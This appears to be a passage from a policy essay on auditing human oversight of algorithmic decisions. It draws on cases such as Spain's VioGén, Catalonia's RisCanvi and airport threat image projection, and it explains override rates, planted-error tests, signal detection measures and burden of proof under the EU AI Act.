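Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and VioGén assigns one of five risk levels, which helps determine how much protection the woman receives. Police are trained to overrule the software if the evidence warrants it, but officials say officers accept its score about 95% of the time. The New York Times reported this figure in an investigation that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

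*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that officers can raise a risk score but can't lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high therefore can't record an override, so some acceptances may conceal disagreement. The audit takes its own 95% acceptance figure from a 2014 study. It also cites research suggesting that officers relied on the scores more when the pandemic increased their workload.

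The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment, and found that VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These figures don't show that officers should have overridden those 55 ratings. About 83% of active cases were at those two levels, so the women who were killed had received higher ratings more often than women in active cases overall. Spain's interior ministry replied that homicides are too rare to predict accurately, and that some happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

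A risk score is also harder to call wrong than a statement about someone's income. By the ministry's figures, 14% of women rated at low risk reported further harm. A low rating can be a reasonable estimate even if an attack follows. To count the rating as an error that the officer missed, an auditor would have to show that the officer had, or could have obtained, evidence of a higher risk. Lobna Hemid's husband killed her seven weeks after VioGén rated her risk as low, and her neighbours told the newspaper that the police hadn't interviewed them. The officer who might override a VioGén score also supplies the answers used to calculate it, so a hurried interview can weaken both the score and the officer's check on it.

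Police logs can also miss later reliance on a score by other officials, such as judges. In 2016, a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing VioGén's rating of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. A police log would record that an officer accepted the score, but not that the judge also relied on it.

Spain has since changed the system, so the 95% figure describes an earlier version. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the new version can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and that police must enter more information.

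Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. About 100 "validators" decide whether the estimated risk fits the information their colleagues entered. An official gave the research group AlgorithmWatch the same percentage, saying that the algorithm's result matches theirs in 95% of cases, "if not more" (AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

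A match does not prove that the validators follow the algorithm. RisCanvi calculates its result from what prison staff have recorded about the inmate, so a validator who read the same information could independently reach the same conclusion. But Euronews (2024) reported that a 2024 audit found frontline staff were confused about how RisCanvi determines the final risk, which would make it hard for them to check the result.

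Martínez Garay (2025) reports in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that both tools identify low-risk people well but also give high ratings in many cases where no further violence follows. Police protection may partly explain this for VioGén, because if a patrol prevents an attack, a correct warning will look like a false alarm in the records. Outsiders can examine this more easily for RisCanvi, because Catalonia publishes anonymised data, while VioGén's data are mostly unavailable. Martínez Garay doubts that either tool, as it stood, met the AI Act's definition of AI, but an auditor would face the same problems with a system that did.

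### Two caseworkers with the same override rate

Individual caseworkers can differ as much as the North and South teams did in the earlier example. Suppose two caseworkers review the same 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and each overrides 50.

| | First caseworker | Second caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected (out of 50) | 40 | 5 |
| Right recommendations spoiled (out of 950) | 10 | 45 |
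| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 10% |
| False-override rate | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 90 |

The first caseworker leaves 10 wrong recommendations in place and adds 10 new errors, making 20 wrong decisions. The second leaves 45 and adds 45, making 90, which is worse than the 50 there would have been without review.

In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-override rate, then

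final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term covers the errors the overseer misses, and the second covers those the overseer adds. For the first caseworker, the sum is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.0105, or about 2%.

An auditor who wants to work out *d* from the override rate, *r*, can rearrange the earlier formula for *r*:

*d* = (*r* − (1 − *e*)*f*) / *e*.

The log gives only the override rate, *r*. If *r* is 5% and the auditor also knows that 5% of the recommendations are wrong, *f* could still be anything from 0 to about 5.3%. If *f* is 0, every override corrects an error and *d* is 100%. If *f* is about 5.3%, every override rejects a right recommendation and *d* is 0%. An override rate of 5% therefore can't show whether oversight is perfect or only does harm, even when the error rate is known.

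The override rate sets an upper limit on detection, because an overseer can't correct more errors than the number of outputs they override. This means *d* can't be higher than *r*/*e*. If independent evidence shows that the software is wrong in 20% of cases and caseworkers override 5%, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors. A low override rate is therefore worrying when the system is often wrong, but may be normal when it is rarely wrong.

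To overcome this limit, the office can have experienced staff recheck a sample of files without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The sample has to include accepted recommendations, because those contain the missed errors. If the staff recheck all 50 of each caseworker's overrides and a random 200 of each caseworker's 950 acceptances, they would expect to find about two missed errors among the first caseworker's acceptances and nine or ten among the second's. With these samples, the first caseworker's detection rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 95%, and the second's from about 5% to 20%. These ranges are wide, but they don't overlap, so the office can still tell the two caseworkers apart. The ranges also assume that the staff who recheck the files are right.

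### What call screeners did when the scores were wrong

A software fault can give an auditor a group of outputs that are known to be wrong. At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, a fault caused the risk-scoring tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and show call screeners incorrect scores. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reports that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

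This is some of the best evidence that overseers can catch errors in ordinary work. Nobody had planted the faulty scores, the screeners didn't know anyone would study their response, and the decisions affected real families. The screeners could also look up a family's history themselves, which probably helped them notice scores that made no sense. In later interviews, staff at the same hotline described pressure not to disagree with the tool too often.

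The result is a difference between two groups of cases, so it doesn't mean that the screeners caught most of the faulty scores. The fault was also in particular inputs. The screeners would have had less chance of noticing if the tool had been wrong about something missing from the family's records.

### Judges who overrode risk scores

American courts provide longer records of overrides. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail but that the number of people released rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges went back to their old habits. An auditor who looked only at the first few months would have overestimated the tool's influence.

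Alex Albright's 2019 study of the same reform, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges were more likely to depart from the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. A single override rate for the whole court would have hidden this difference. The benefits office should therefore calculate its override rates separately for different groups of applicants.

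In Virginia, judges received scores predicting whether people convicted of serious crimes would reoffend. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores influenced sentences but did not clearly reduce reoffending, partly because judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

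Many of these departures would count as false overrides if the only aim were to prevent crime. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. The judges may have understood the score and pursued an aim that it left out. An auditor needs to know what a decision was supposed to achieve before classifying an override as right or wrong.

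The quality of overrides can vary widely within one profession. In their 2023 paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared bail judges with an algorithm. When judges overrode it, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. The two caseworkers in the example are therefore plausible, and an average for the whole office could hide the difference between them.

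### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

Review times can show that a person did not examine a case. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. According to a former Cigna doctor, they could sign off 50 claims at a time without opening the patients' files.

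At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews would take about 100 hours. A doctor can't open a medical file in that time, let alone read it. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system used simple sorting technology rather than AI, sped up payment for routine procedures and applied only after patients had received treatment. These points are relevant to how much harm the practice did, but they aren't evidence that the doctors studied each file.

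Times that are merely short, like the 15 seconds that specialists in the Chinese trial spent on each chatbot report, are harder to interpret. An auditor can set a realistic minimum for the benefits office by timing experienced caseworkers as they check the income figure against the payslips. If the fastest caseworker takes 90 seconds, a 20-second review is worth investigating.

The auditor also has to know how review time is measured. A caseworker might study 20 files during the morning and approve them all within a minute before lunch. If the log records only the approvals, each file will appear to have taken three seconds. Logs can also overstate review time, since a file that stays open for half an hour may have spent 25 minutes behind an email window. A long review time shows that the caseworker had an opportunity to read the file, but not that they read it.

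### Whether overseers lose their skills

A gradual loss of skill can also go unnoticed in logs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 paper by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. It compared the doctors' non-AI colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after.

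Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less attentive when they work without it.

The study was observational, so other changes could explain some or all of the fall. Including those done with AI, the clinics carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so the fall may reflect a change in habits that practice could reverse.

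An overseer who can no longer do the task alone may not recognise when the system does it badly, and override rates give little warning of this. Suppose the benefits office's rate falls from 5% to 2% over two years. The software may be making fewer errors, or the caseworkers may have stopped noticing them. The periodic tests of unaided decisions that the EDPS recommends could show which has happened, and frequent tests would also keep caseworkers in practice.

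### Patterns that justify an investigation

Auditors can use logs to decide what to investigate, although logs rarely prove that oversight works. Each pattern in the table would justify opening the files and talking to the people involved.

| Pattern in the log | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals faster than anyone could read the file | No real review could have taken place | Caseworker read the files earlier and approved them together |
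| No overrides during a known fault | Caseworkers accepted outputs that were wrong | The fault did not affect the recommendation itself |
| Decisions on files whose attachments nobody opened | Caseworker relied on the software's summary | Caseworker read paper copies |
| The same reason, word for word, on dozens of overrides | Caseworker may be copying text to satisfy the form | One software error affected all of the files |
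| Overrides stop after a staff meeting or late in the day | Pressure or tiredness may be affecting decisions | Easier cases arrived in that period |
| One caseworker's rate is far from colleagues' rates on similar files | Either that caseworker or the colleagues may be misjudging cases | The office sends this person the difficult cases |

A known fault is particularly informative because it removes the uncertainty about *e*. Suppose the software company announces that version 4.2 wrongly recommended refusal for 60 self-employed applicants between 3 and 17 March. Every recommendation in this group was wrong, so *e* is 1 and the override rate equals the detection rate. If caseworkers overrode 45 of the 60, they caught 75% of the errors. If they overrode none, they missed every error, even though the files may have contained the correct information.

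Such faults occur too irregularly to serve as a routine test, and they show only how well caseworkers detect one kind of error. Planted errors can measure detection rates more systematically.

### When the figures become targets

A manager who learns that a very low override rate looks bad may tell caseworkers to override at least 5% of recommendations. The easiest way to comply is to pick files at random. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a caseworker who met the target this way would on average correct 2.5 wrong recommendations and overturn 47.5 right ones. The office would end up with 95 wrong decisions instead of 50.

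Staff could also meet the target less harmfully, for example by overriding borderline cases in which either decision is defensible, or by changing a trivial detail if the software counts that as an override. A maximum rate would discourage overrides, as the call screeners' belief in an unwritten limit suggests. If the office instead required three minutes per file, caseworkers could open a file and do something else until the time had passed.

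Auditors can reduce the incentive to game the figures by using them to choose which files to examine, without setting a required rate or ranking staff by them. They can also compare several records that are hard to falsify together. A caseworker can easily leave a file open for three minutes, but reviewing the application properly would be simpler than also opening the right attachments, writing a specific reason and reaching a decision that an independent colleague confirms, all without a real review.

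More detailed logs, which record every click and pause, also let managers monitor how fast each caseworker works, and caseworkers who fear this may hurry through difficult files. The office could let only auditors see individual review times and give managers only team averages, provided that the auditors can still trace a suspicious decision to the person who made it.

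## Testing overseers with planted errors

A planted error is a wrong output that someone inserts on purpose to see whether the overseer catches it. If the benefits office plants 20 wrong recommendations among its caseworkers' ordinary files and the caseworkers override 15, their detection rate for those errors is 75%. An auditor can also measure a detection rate from a known software fault, but nobody can schedule such a fault.

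Planting errors is the most direct test of oversight, because the tester knows the right answers while the caseworkers do their normal job. Unlike in a training assessment, the caseworkers don't know which files are part of the test.

### The forced-error mode in the Spanish guide

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, suggests that an AI system include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs under controlled conditions. The mode is meant to test people's judgment and possible overconfidence, to evaluate how well they can monitor the system. AESIA lists it as a way to meet Article 14(4)(b), the provision on automation bias.

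The provider builds the mode and describes it in the manuals. The deployer uses it before the system goes live and as a training exercise, and analyses how people respond. In AESIA's family-aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. In the insulin-pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and give the correct one.

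AESIA restricts the mode to test environments, which may contain realistic data and cases, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. This precaution is sensible for an insulin pump. But officials who log in to a test environment know that no family depends on their answer, so the result shows what they can catch when they expect errors.

The guide leaves most of the test design open, including how many errors to plant, how many correct outputs to mix in and what share of the errors overseers should catch. In both examples the system proposes something wrong, so neither tests for omission errors.

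### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long planted errors in live work. In threat image projection, software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. A security screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was fictional. The software also records each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they report.

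The EU's detailed rules are in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998 (European Commission, 2015), which has since been amended. The original text requires screeners who operate X-ray equipment to pass a standardised image test before they start and to be recertified at least every three years. Recertification requires the same test and an evaluation of their performance at work. In between, they need either six hours of image training and testing every six months or training through live projection. Live projection counts only if the library has at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. Screeners must receive their results. The AI Act, by comparison, requires only "necessary" competence and training.

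Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. They report hit rates of about 80% to 90% in earlier research and 88% at the European airport they studied.

These figures may overstate how well screeners find real threats, because a screener could score well partly by learning to recognise fakes. Riz à Porta's group asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. Judging by the ratings, 34% of such images contain a visible flaw or show an unrealistic scenario. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a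 tray but only 8% of those with a bag. The researchers still think that projection serves its purpose, since the screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic even when asked to look for flaws.

Baggage screeners have done much worse in other measurements. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95%. The two figures come from different airports and methods, so artificial images can't explain the whole gap. Still, an auditor shouldn't treat a hit rate on planted threats as the detection rate for real ones.

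An organisation that chooses its own planted errors can choose easy ones. The UK has an approved national library of fictional threats, which the Department for Transport lists for equipment operators. AI regulators could create similar libraries of errors for widely used systems, though they would have to replace the cases as staff came to recognise them.

### Why people miss rare errors

Real threats in baggage are extremely rare, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The effect also appears with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards, and among trained radiologists and airport screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and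 colleagues, 2026) puts the share of cases that contain a target well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

People who rarely find a target become more reluctant to report one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also answer "nothing there" sooner, after looking at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

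An overseer's detection rate may therefore fall as the AI system improves. A test can also give too favourable a result if it contains far more errors than ordinary work. Suppose 14 caseworkers share the office's 1,000 applications a month, or about 71 each, and the software is wrong in 1% of cases. Each caseworker sees a wrong recommendation about once every six weeks. Planting even one error a month for each caseworker would more than double that rate.

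Planted errors can themselves make people more watchful. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

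In another experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted displays contained one letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Planting a letter often improved its detection even when the students received no feedback. A test can therefore change the behaviour it is meant to measure, and do so unevenly. If the benefits office planted only insurance payments miscounted as income, its caseworkers might look harder for those errors but not for unflagged letters of dismissal. Searching for letters on a screen is very different from reading an application, so the size of this effect in an office is unknown.

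Planted cases may not improve detection in practice. In earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. An office has better grounds for using planted errors to measure oversight than to improve it.

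### Sensitivity and response threshold

A caseworker may fail to correct a planted error because they don't recognize it, or because they suspect it but need more evidence before overriding the AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these causes using signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception.

The theory assumes that each output raises some suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap because some wrong outputs look fine and some right ones look odd. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the overseer reports an error at a given level of suspicion, and can be pictured as a threshold that suspicion has to cross.

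In the standard version, with *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-override rate, the two measures are

sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)

threshold = −½ [*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)],

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The North team in the earlier example caught 60% of wrong recommendations and overrode 5% of right ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.9. The South team, with 15% and 10%, has a sensitivity of only 0.2. Its members could barely tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

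The table shows three invented caseworkers who all have the North team's sensitivity. Each reviews 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong.

| Caseworker | Threshold | Detection rate | False-override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1.5 | 30% | 0.8% | 77 |
| Middling | 0.7 | 60% | 5% | 85 |
| Suspicious | 0.1 | 80% | 14.5% | 151 |

When a test includes both right and wrong recommendations, the suspicious caseworker makes the most wrong decisions and is no better than the other two at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A test with only wrong recommendations would make this caseworker look like the best overseer. The trusting caseworker makes the fewest wrong decisions but misses 70 of the 100 errors. If missing an error did four times as much harm as overriding a right recommendation, the middling caseworker would do best.

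The distinction also helps an office choose a remedy. Low sensitivity calls for better training or information, such as a screen that shows the payslips. A high threshold may result from long override forms or a manager who complains about overrides, which a course on benefits law wouldn't change. The software's design can also shift the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two ways of presenting AI advice can lead to equal accuracy but different patterns of error, and finds that experts can be affected too.

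Both measures need a fair number of cases. Someone who catches every planted error has a detection rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite, so the formulas can't score that person without a correction.

### Unfair outputs

It is simple to score how well overseers detect inaccurate outputs once the right answers are known. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that the same approach works for unfair outputs, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Until then, nobody can say whether an overseer who reports unfairness has found an error or raised a false alarm.

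Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one district qualify for housing aid, and 40 of 100 from another. Software that made no mistakes would recommend 60 grants in the first district and 40 in the second. An overseer who requires equal error rates should accept this, while one who requires equal grant rates should report it. A test can't determine which overseer is right.

It is also unclear who should choose the standard. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a recruitment software provider that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups, and ask whether that interpretation of fairness would bind the employer's overseer. An auditor should therefore ask for the standard in writing before the test.

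Some unfairness can't be seen in any single file. If the software refuses slightly too many applicants from one district, each refusal may still look reasonable. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish overseers who check individual outputs in real time from those who look for problems in data collected over days or weeks, and they give fairness between groups as an example of what the second kind checks. The office could test this by planting a disparity between districts in a test copy of its monthly statistics and seeing whether the person responsible reports it. It would be unfair to fail a caseworker on this test if they never see the statistics.

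### Designing a test for the benefits office

The office should base planted errors on ones the software really makes, which it can find in successful appeals, rechecked files and the provider's list of known weaknesses. A planted error has to be consistent throughout the file. If the software normally explains its recommendation, the explanation must support the wrong answer as convincingly as it would in a real case. Experienced staff who won't take the test can rate the files for realism beforehand, as the airport screeners did. The office should vary the errors and keep at least one type out of recent training, to see whether caseworkers can catch something they haven't practised.

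Two experienced caseworkers should then decide each file separately, without seeing the software's recommendation or each other's answer. If they disagree, the file isn't suitable for measuring detection. Settling the answers before the test also prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the results. The office might use this set:

| Planted files | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation to refuse | 10 | Errors that deprive people of aid |
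| Wrong recommendation to grant | 10 | Errors that cost public money |
| Problem that the software failed to flag | 10 | Omission errors |
| Right recommendation with nothing missing | 60 | False overrides |

Some of the fictional files must contain correct recommendations. Nobody knows the right answers for the real files, so they can't be used to calculate a false-override rate. And if every fictional file contained an error, a caseworker who recognised one as fictional would know to override it.

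The office also needs to set a pass mark in advance. One established way is the Angoff method, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI. Judges estimate the probability that a barely competent person would succeed on each item, and the pass mark is the sum of their average estimates. If they put 12 of the wrong recommendations at 95% and the other eight at 70%, the pass mark is 11.4 + 5.6 = 17 out of 20. Peh and colleagues also cap the score after a serious failure instead of deducting a few points. The office could apply such a cap when someone misses an obvious error that would leave a family homeless.

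Staff should know that tests take place but not when or in which files. Fictional applications need ordinary reference numbers, dates and attachments, and should arrive through the usual queue. Small technical differences can reveal a test. Riz à Porta's group asked nine screeners whether a noise or a short delay ever revealed a projected threat, and all said no. Caseworkers may phone an applicant to check a detail, so somebody on the test team has to answer.

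No planted error may reach a real person. The office can attach wrong recommendations only to fictional applicants and mark those files so that the letter and payment systems can detect them but caseworkers can't. Both systems should reject marked files. The test team should check that this works before planting any files, keep a list of all planted files and account for each one at the end of the day. It must also keep the files out of official statistics and any data used to retrain the software. These precautions answer much of AESIA's worry about live use, but they depend on software working correctly. Where a mistake could kill someone, as with the insulin pump, a realistic test environment remains the better choice.

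Afterwards, the test team should tell caseworkers which files were planted and review the missed errors with them. Gaube and colleagues break successful monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If a caseworker missed a one-off insurance payment, the bank statement may have failed to load, the caseworker may not have opened it, or they may have read it and misunderstood the rule. The team should also ask whether anyone realised during the test that some files were planted. Immediate feedback, as used at airports, teaches people more quickly but makes the planted files easier to guess.

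Secret tests can easily feel like a trap. Individual results are personal data, so data protection law applies, and national law may require the office to consult staff representatives. The office should explain in advance what it will record, who will see it and how long it will keep it. Caseworkers should be able to see and challenge their results. After a poor score, extra training followed by a new test, as at the airports, is more reasonable than a reprimand, especially when the score rests on a few files.

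### How many planted errors are enough

If a caseworker catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. In the long run, the caseworker might miss almost none of these errors or nearly a third of them.

To show with 95% confidence that an overseer catches at least 90% of planted errors, the test needs 29 catches in a row. Someone with a true detection rate of exactly 90% would have a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of doing this, whereas 28 in a row would be too few because the chance would be 5.2%. In general, the number of catches in a row, *n*, must be large enough that *p*ⁿ is at most 0.05, where *p* is the detection rate to be shown.

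| Detection rate to be shown | Catches in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

If the person may miss one error, showing that they catch 90% of errors takes 45 catches out of 46. A demanding standard also fails many good overseers, since someone who catches 95% of errors in the long run has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. By the same arithmetic, showing that a caseworker overrides fewer than 5% of right recommendations takes 59 right recommendations with no overrides.

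These calculations assume that the cases are independent, meaning that once the detection rate is known, one result doesn't help predict the next. Repeated cases from one person often break this assumption. If all 20 planted errors involve one-off insurance payments, a caseworker will catch all or none of them, depending on whether they know the rule. The 20 files then provide little more information than a single file would. Peh and colleagues recommend treating questions that share the same material as a single unit, and note that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. A caseworker who spots one planted error may also read the next few files more carefully.

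The problem is different when an auditor wants to generalise from a few people to a large agency. Suppose the agency has 500 caseworkers, and the auditor gives 20 planted errors to each of ten. They catch 180 of the 200. If all 200 results were independent, the interval would be about 85% to 94%. But results from the same person resemble each other, because some people are more careful than others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by

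1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. If *ρ* is 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, and the 200 cases are worth only about 42 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 77% to 97%. Giving two errors to each of 100 caseworkers would also take 200 cases, but these would be worth about 167. To judge the agency, the auditor should therefore test many people with a few errors each. To judge one caseworker, there is no substitute for many varied errors.

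### Noticing that the whole system is failing

Overseers may correct individual errors without realising that the system has broken down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system that was supposedly 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

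The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. At the end, when every answer from the AI was wrong, they were still rejecting many of them. But only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their accuracy with the AI. A real malfunction would probably be less extreme, so these percentages may not apply in a clinic.

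The benefits office should therefore test the power to stop the system as well as the power to override it. It could plant wrong refusals, all from one postcode, in several caseworkers' files and see whether anyone reports the pattern and how long that takes. If each caseworker corrects the two planted errors they receive but tells nobody, the detection rate will be perfect, even though nobody would have stopped the software in a real malfunction.

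Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if people with AI do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than people without AI. To apply the second criterion, the office would have to give caseworkers some of the planted files without the AI's recommendation. Participants in the heart experiment failed to beat the AI when it was 90% accurate, and did worse than unaided colleagues when it was unreliable.

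### Objections to planted errors

Staff time is an obvious obstacle. At ten minutes a file, the set of 90 would take each caseworker 15 hours. All 14 caseworkers would need 210 hours, more than the 167 hours they spend on a month's real applications. The office could instead divide one set among them, which would take 15 hours in total but give only a rough average for the office, without identifying who needs help. Langer and colleagues add that results may not transfer between contexts, and that it is unclear whether every software update or change of staff requires a new test. A provider could save its customers some work by preparing realistic files for all of them, as long as an independent body checked that the files weren't too easy.

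A planted error may also be easier to catch than a real one. The airport images show that this can happen even in a mature system with thousands of them. Using past errors that caseworkers missed makes the test harder, but can make it too hard, because those errors were difficult enough to be missed before. An office should report results separately for each source of errors, since a single percentage depends on the mix.

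In many fields, experts disagree about the right answer. Two recruiters, for example, may reasonably prefer different candidates. The office can restrict the test to clear cases, such as a rejected applicant who meets every stated requirement, but the result then doesn't show how well overseers handle borderline cases, where they may have the most to contribute.

Overseers who suspect a test may read more carefully or override more often than usual, so a jump in the override rate when a test begins is a sign that they have noticed it. An inspector who announces a two-week test each spring will learn only how caseworkers perform when they know they are being tested. Airports largely avoid this problem by projecting fake threats onto X-ray screens all year round, so that any extra vigilance becomes part of the normal job. But continuous testing is slow. At one planted wrong recommendation a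 month, it takes 20 months to collect 20 results for one caseworker, and by then the software will probably have changed.

Oversight is hardest to test when a system is very accurate and its few remaining errors are beyond the overseer's ability to check. An auditor can only plant errors that somebody can identify, so the test leaves out those that nobody at the office could recognise. A caseworker might catch 29 obvious errors in a row and still be unable to spot a subtle one that depends on foreign tax law. Planting subtle errors gives a more accurate result, which may be that reviewing individual outputs achieves nothing.

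The office would then need a different safeguard, such as specialists who recheck a random sample or someone who monitors outcomes over time. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written before the AI Act became law, argued that the Act should acknowledge that human oversight may not always work and require randomised trials to test whether it does. The piece proposed that nobody should use an AI system in its current form if a trial showed that overseers could not prevent its biases.

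## Who must prove that oversight works, and how an audit combines the evidence

A planted-error test can show that the benefits office's caseworkers miss most wrong refusals, but the AI Act does not expressly require the office to run one. If someone challenges the office's oversight, the outcome may therefore depend on who has to produce evidence and how convincing it must be.

The AI Act puts more of this burden on providers than on deployers. Under Article 16, a provider must demonstrate that its system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 14, if a national authority makes a reasoned request. Article 26 requires a deployer only to cooperate with the authorities. A regulator that wanted to fine the benefits office would normally have to prove that the office had assigned the wrong people or supported them badly. Article 5(2) of the GDPR is stricter and requires the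 office to be able to demonstrate its own compliance. The AI Act sets no standard of proof for oversight failures, so national procedural law largely determines how certain a court or regulator must be.

### Proving automation bias in a single case

Suppose an applicant loses a flat after a caseworker signs a wrong refusal, and the applicant blames automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one decision is rarely enough to prove such a bias, because the caseworker might have made the same mistake without seeing the AI's recommendation. Psychologists usually detect the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, and recreating the office's work for one lawsuit would probably cost too much and take too long.

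Even a perfect experiment might not help this applicant. In the earlier example of 100 test files, caseworkers got 30 wrong on their own and 50 wrong when the software gave them wrong advice. If wrong advice never prevents a mistake, 30 of those 50 wrong decisions would have happened anyway, so the chance that the advice caused any particular one is 20 in 50, or 40%. An applicant who had to show that automation bias was more likely than not the cause would lose. A regulator could use the same figures to make a strong case that the office as a whole was failing to protect applicants.

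People may also disagree about the right answer. In the recruitment example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider considers the selection fair if every group's interview rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair by the provider's measure. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer may reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law has so far relied more on context than on such statistics. If the provider, the employer and the court use different standards, they can't agree on whether the output the overseer followed was wrong.

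A standardised psychological test for automation bias might one day make proof easier. Laux and Ruschemeier are cautious about this because psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

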